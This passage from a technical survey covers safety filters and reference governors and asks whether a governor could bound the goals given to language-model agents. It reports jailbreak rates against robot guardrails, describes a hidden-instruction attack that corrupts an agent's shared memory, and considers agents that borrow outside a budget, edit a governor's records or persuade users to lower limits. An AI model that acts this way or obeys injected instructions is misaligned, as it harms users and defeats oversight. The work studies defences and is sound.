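Freire and Nicotra later proved a formal link. They start from the dynamic safety margin, the name for the distance to a violation that sets the command's speed in an explicit reference governor. In the Lyapunov version, with *V* the Lyapunov function and Γ(v) its largest safe value for the command *v*, the main part of the margin is

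Δ(x, v) = Γ(v) − V(x, v)

They prove that a dynamic safety margin is a control barrier function for the state and the command taken together. In this combined system, the filter chooses both the action and how fast the command changes.

The proof relies on the governor's fallback, which applies the existing stabilising controller's action and holds the command constant. If the filter does the same, the margin by definition cannot fall below zero. Freire and Nicotra show that there is always an α for which this choice satisfies the barrier condition. The filter therefore always has a solution, which is not guaranteed if an engineer simply guesses *h*.

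Their filter minimises the change to the proposed action plus a weight η times the change to the preferred command speed. With a very large η it behaves much like the explicit reference governor, but with a small η it can use the command as a moving safe point while the action differs from the stabilising controller's. In simulations of two nonlinear systems, it outperformed the explicit governor. Barrier functions built from predictions of a backup controller sometimes did better still but took more computation.

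*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) extends the theorem to disturbances with a known bound. A disturbance can keep the machine from settling exactly, even when the command is held constant. The Lyapunov version therefore also requires Γ(v) to be at least as large as the level to which the worst disturbance can push *V*. The filter excludes commands too close to a limit because they fail this test.

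### Tests with learning agents

Li and colleagues tested a robust action governor on adaptive cruise control in 2021. In their simulation, an agent sets a car's acceleration twice a second, between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. The agent earns the most reward for following 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, and must stay between 1 and 2 seconds behind. The governor treats the front car's acceleration as a disturbance between −1.5 and 1.5 metres per second squared, a range taken from a standard city driving cycle. It accepts an action only if the next state is safe for every disturbance in that range.

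The agent began with a policy that aimed for a gap of 2.5 seconds, outside the limits. Without the governor, it often broke the limits at first and still occasionally did after training. With the governor, it never broke them in any of 20 training runs, and it learned faster. Each correction took about 30 milliseconds, well within the half-second between actions. But the guarantee covers only the disturbances in the model, and a driver in an emergency can brake several times harder than 1.5 metres per second squared.

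The designer also has to decide what the agent learns from a correction. Li and colleagues credit the reward from the corrected action to the action the agent proposed, so the agent learns as if its own action had been carried out. Fang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction, which teaches the agent to stop proposing unsafe actions. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to machines with uncertain parameters, such as parameters that change through ageing or damage.

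Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not make the agent's final policy worse, though many researchers have worried that it does. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if it keeps the agent in the largest possible safe set. The theorem also requires training to start inside that set, rewards to be bounded, and the environment and the filter not to change over time.

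Under these conditions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, and an algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. The best policy the agent can learn scores as well as the best safe policy, because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every unsafe policy into a safe one. The result doesn't cover how long learning takes. If a filter uses a smaller safe set than necessary, the same argument shows only that the agent can match the best policy within that smaller set.

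Oh and colleagues then ran tests in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small three-wheeled car drives to a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle without touching the walls. They compared two filters with two ordinary learning methods, using five training runs for each. The ordinary methods were constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected number of violations, and soft actor-critic, which ends the episode after a violation.

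Computing a perfect filter was not feasible for a problem with more than 40 observed quantities, so both filters used a fallback policy trained with reinforcement learning. The simpler filter also relied on a learned estimate of which states are safe. Errors in that estimate led to some violations, though fewer than with either ordinary method. The other filter checked each proposed action by simulating that action and then the fallback policy until the car stopped. It had no violations in either task. Agents trained with either filter matched or beat the final scores of the ordinary methods, and the car scored clearly higher on the circle with the simulation-based filter.

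The guarantee therefore still holds with a learned fallback if the filter checks the fallback before every action, but not if the safety check itself is learned. The simulation does the same job as the prediction in a nonlinear reference governor. Both rely on a model, so on a real car the guarantee would be only as good as that model.

Yin and colleagues instead check a learned filter after training. Reinforcement learning tunes the constraints inside an optimisation problem like the predictive filter's, so the filter needs no model while it trains or runs. Afterwards, a second optimisation searches for a safe state and a proposed action for which the filter would let the machine leave the safe set. If the search proves that no such pair exists, the filter is safe. But this second problem is non-convex, so it can be hard to solve, and it contains the machine's matrices *A* and *B*, so the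 proof needs a model even though training doesn't. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation exactly, while the fast version stops after a fixed number of iterations, typically about ten.

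## Could a governor bound the goals given to an AI agent?

The learning agents in the last section each control one machine. A newer kind of AI agent runs on a language model, a program that reads and writes text. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines such an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a series of actions that the language model chooses as it goes. It might query a database, send an email or pay a bill. A person sets the agent's goal much as a driver sets a steering angle, so a governor could in principle sit between the person and the agent and scale back a goal that goes too far.

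### From commands to goals

No published work appears to propose a reference governor for bounding an AI agent's goals, so this mapping comes from the definition of the governor. The user's request is the requested command *r*, and the goal the agent receives is the applied command *v*. The agent and everything it acts on, such as accounts, files and websites, form the closed loop. The outcomes that must never happen define the constraints. A goal is admissible if the agent could pursue it indefinitely from the present situation without causing any of those outcomes. The governor gives the agent the admissible goal nearest to the request, and keeps the previous goal if no admissible goal is nearer.

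The κ rule also needs goals that lie on a scale, such as "spend up to 5,000" or "contact up to 200 customers". It doesn't work for "plan my wedding", because there is no point halfway between that goal and the previous one. An engineer would first have to attach numerical limits to the goal, and the governor could then adjust only those limits.

The closest published scheme is in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), which models an agent as a feedback loop that advances one decision at a time, with the user's intent as its set-point. The intent reaches the agent unchanged, so the scheme has an *r* but no separate *v*. Its guardrails check the agent's actions and feed the result back into its planning. The scheme also adjusts how much agents may do without human review, allowing more while their error rate is low and less as errors accumulate.

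*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes another design that uses the name "governor". It has one module in front of the agent and one behind it. The first works out which types of action are morally permitted and passes the list to the agent. The second checks the action the agent then chooses. This restricts how the agent may pursue its goal, but it doesn't replace the goal with a more modest one.

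### A purchasing agent

Suppose a purchasing agent can draw on an account that holds 6,000. The balance must never fall below 2,000, and up to 1,500 in earlier charges has yet to clear. The agent's current goal allows it to spend 1,000, and it has not spent any of that yet. The user now asks it to spend 5,000.

In the worst case, all the charges clear and the agent spends its whole goal, which leaves 6,000 − 1,500 − *v*. This must be at least 2,000, so the largest admissible goal is 2,500. The governor moves from the old goal towards the request by

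κ = (2,500 − 1,000) / (5,000 − 1,000) = 0.375

Passing on the full request could have overdrawn the account by 500.

If the charges clear at only 900, the account holds 5,100 with nothing outstanding, so the governor can raise the goal to 3,100. If a deposit of 2,000 then arrives, the full request becomes admissible, because the balance would end at 2,100. The agent's own purchases don't change the worst-case final balance, because each 100 it spends lowers both the balance and the amount it may still spend by 100. The old goal therefore remains admissible, and the governor has the same recursive feasibility as on the cart.

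Suppose the goal is again 2,500 and the items on the user's list cost 5,000. The agent spends 2,500 from the account and borrows the rest on a new credit line. The engineer's model includes the account and its pending charges, but not loans. The charges clear at 1,500 and the balance settles at exactly 2,000, so every check passes. Then the lender collects a first repayment of 250, and the balance falls to 1,750. Holding the goal at 2,500, or even cutting it to zero, wouldn't stop the repayments.

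Finding the loan earlier would not have made the κ rule work. Suppose the engineer adds debts to the model just after the agent borrows, before it has spent anything from the account. Charges of 1,500 and a debt of 2,500 then use up everything above the floor, so the only admissible goal is zero. The κ rule can't reach zero because it searches only between 2,500 and 5,000. Oveissi and Goel describe the same failure in controllers that revise their model while running.

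The engineer can close this gap by including loans in the model. But the agent might also sign up for a subscription, accept a contract with a cancellation fee or get another agent to place the order. Listing everything the agent might do that eventually affects the account is much harder than doing the simple arithmetic of the account itself.

### What existing guards correct

Researchers have built several guards for language-model agents, but these either correct the agent's plan or actions, or accept or reject the command.

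*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safety system for robots that follow plans written by a language model. Users can often jailbreak such a model, wording a prompt so that the model writes a harmful plan. RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model that never sees the user's prompt. This model receives a few general rules, such as not harming people, and a map of the robot's surroundings. It turns them into constraints in temporal logic, for example that the robot must never enter a certain room. A conventional algorithm then checks the plan against these constraints.

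The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours in simulation, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. An automated jailbreaking program succeeded in 92.3% of attempts on the unguarded robot and 2.3% on the guarded one. When the attacker could also read the guard's map and constraints and adapt to them, it succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. The guard did not block any of the harmless tasks. Most of the protection depends on how well the second model reasons. In one set of environments, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step before writing the constraints.

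Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard's output as the plan that follows the original as closely as safety allows, which would make RoboGuard a command governor for plans. But their published algorithm returns the whole plan if it meets every constraint and otherwise returns only the safety constraints, so one unsafe step causes the entire plan to be discarded.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot starts planning. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, and fixed rules then determine the response. SafeGate rejects a command if it poses a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If important information is missing, it asks the user. Otherwise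 it accepts the command and attaches conditions that must hold while the robot works, and any violation halts the robot.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with another constraint-based system called SELP and with two general language models, on 230 commands:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
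| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | cannot refer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | cannot refer |

SafeGate did best on the clear-cut commands, though its designers also wrote the benchmark. On ambiguous commands, it asked for clarification far less often than the general models did. RoboGuard's poor result seems to come from hazards its rules don't cover. In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard let through 28, including all those where the danger came from missing information or from what the robot left behind.

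Obi and colleagues list repairing unsafe commands as future work. A reference governor does this kind of repair. It would change a request to spend 5,000 into a goal of 2,500, whereas SafeGate can only accept, refuse or ask.

Refusal can itself be dangerous. If a program steering a car detects an obstacle and stops steering, it may cause the crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore trained a guard called ReGuard to supply a safer action. It has the three parts of a safety filter, but it works from a text description of the situation. Through reinforcement learning in a simulator, it estimates the value

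V(z) = max over policies ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s(t)) )

Here *z* is the agent's summary of what it has observed, *s(t)* is the true state of the world and ℓ is the distance to failure. The value is the smallest distance to failure the agent would ever reach if it did its best to avoid failure from now on. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard replaces an action when it estimates that the action would make failure unavoidable.

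In a driving simulation, ReGuard steered a car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs, against 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A guard with direct access to the car's true position did so in 85.2%. A guard that only detects danger and stops had the fewest crashes, because the run ended before they could happen, but the car reached its goal no more often than with no guard.

In a shopping simulation, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model from which the researchers built ReGuard succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank these methods.

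*VLSA* (2025) also corrects actions. It uses control barrier functions to adjust a robot's movements around obstacles, and leaves the instruction as it was.

### The five preconditions

A governor for goals needs the same five conditions as the one on the cart. The starting condition is the easiest to meet because the purchasing agent can begin with a goal of zero, as long as the account can cover its pending charges.

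Estimating the state is harder, because some commitments don't show up in any account. For example, the agent may have emailed a supplier to promise an order. RoboGuard has a similar weakness, since it derives its constraints from a map and can't protect a person who isn't on the map yet. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly corrupted map would lead to safety failures.

The constraints may also be wrong, in which case a guard can enforce them correctly and still allow a dangerous result. Jahn and colleagues imagine an AI therapist with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The rule covers the patient's location, so the AI does nothing. A human adviser then has to add a rule that reporting a risk of harm comes first.

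For a model, Pandya and colleagues need a simulator that reliably reproduces the consequences of actions, which they say many agent tasks still lack. Even in their driving task, where three numbers describe the car, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It classified only 56% of the unrecoverable actions as unsafe.

The hardest condition to meet is a stable closed loop. An AI agent meets the equivalent condition if it predictably pursues the goal it receives and stays within it. Holding the spending goal at 2,500 is a safe fallback only if the agent doesn't spend 4,000 anyway.

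*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that the same agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task, and that what it reads early on influences what it does later. A governor could still treat this variation as a bounded disturbance if every path stayed within the goal. But Telukunta and colleagues point out that agents can take actions their designers never specified or intended, so an engineer can't assume that every path will stay within the goal.

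One of Pandya and colleagues' experiments gives an idea of how much less effective a guard is when it can only influence the decision-maker. ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, and the researchers supplied ReGuard with the correct manoeuvre each time. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the car still failed in 57.1% of runs, compared with 67.8% without the guard. A governor for goals is in much the same position, because the agent still chooses every action.

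An engineer can rely less on the agent's obedience by making *v* the limit on its payment card instead of a sentence in its instructions. Telukunta and colleagues recommend enforcing budget caps this way, at the gateway that handles the agent's requests. The governor sets the limit, and the gateway refuses any payment over it. The protection then comes from a check on actions, and it covers only payments that pass through the gateway, which excludes a loan from an outside lender.

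### Arguments for and against the transfer

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much safety research tests particular models under particular conditions, so it is hard to generalise the results or predict how several safeguards will interact. Control theory offers a common mathematical language and guarantees that hold over a stated range of conditions.

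Perrier illustrates this with a toy model in which a safety score depends linearly on the weights, the numbers that a language model learns in training:

y(t) = cᵀ w(t) + noise

One controller adjusts the weights *w* during training, and another makes small corrections to the output. Because the model is linear and the vector *c* is known, standard formulas give the best controller. A real language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows a vector that converts them into a reliable safety score.

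Perrier replies to this objection that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. The cart's governor supports this only for disturbances with a known bound. A governor also needs a faithful, workable model of the AI agent before it can guarantee anything, and Perrier lists developing such models as a task for future research.

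There was a similar exchange about agents that keep learning after release. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) argues that developers will have to keep measuring and correcting such agents, because good initial training won't be enough. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.) In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, which makes control theory "a framework at best". This objection is more serious for a governor than for feedback in general, because a governor's guarantee depends on its predictions, while feedback can correct errors that nobody predicted.

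There is also a practical reason to put a guard outside the agent, which is that a company using an AI agent often can't inspect or change its model's weights. Pandya and colleagues put the same guard around three language models without access to their weights, and with each model it had the highest success rate of the guards they tested.

A governor for goals would not automatically share this advantage. ReGuard takes over when danger is near, so it mainly has to predict the results of its own actions. A governor leaves the agent in charge, so it has to predict what that particular agent will do. A new version of the agent may therefore need a new admissible set, just as the cart needs one when its gain changes. The engineer can avoid this by assuming the worst that any agent could do with its permissions. In the purchasing example, this means assuming that the agent will spend the full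 amount set as its goal.

This also suggests the best reply to the objection that nobody has a validated model of open-ended settings. The governor could be confined to quantities that somebody already counts and can cap, such as money, computing time or the number of messages sent. It would then need no model of the agent's reasoning, but it wouldn't protect against harm that doesn't show up in those quantities, such as a single defamatory email.

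Another objection is that people can't specify all the outcomes they want to avoid. *Systems Analysis AI Alignment and the Principal Agent* points out that engineering can be used to maintain a constraint, but not to decide what it should be or settle conflicts between the people it affects. Perrier discusses a related problem, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the purchasing example, the balance is supposed to reflect the user's financial position, but the agent kept it at its floor while putting the user in debt.

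Perrier replies that every method that optimises a stated objective has this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for planning against the worst case. A governor also needs only a list of outcomes to avoid, which is easier to write than a full account of what people value. But the list helps only if it includes the outcome that matters, and the engineer in the example didn't think of loans.

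Finally, the agent may interfere with the governor itself, which a truck can't do. An agent with access to files and email might change the records that the governor reads, or persuade the user to lower the floor. Telukunta and colleagues describe a possible attack in which hidden instructions in a document cause an agent to write false entries into a memory it shares with other agents. A governor that took its balance from such a memory would approve unsafe goals.

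The natural defence is to keep the guard and its data out of the agent's reach. RoboGuard does part of this by hiding the user's prompt from its second language model, and it stopped about 95% of attacks even when the attacker could read its internal state. But those attackers could only choose the words of the prompt and couldn't edit the map or the rules, so the result is little evidence of how RoboGuard would perform against an agent that can edit them.

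Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume–Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of enforcement can make a language-model agent safe. The purchasing example is consistent with that view. A card limit would cap the spending of an agent that ignores its spending goal, but the user would still need another safeguard to stop it from signing a loan agreement.
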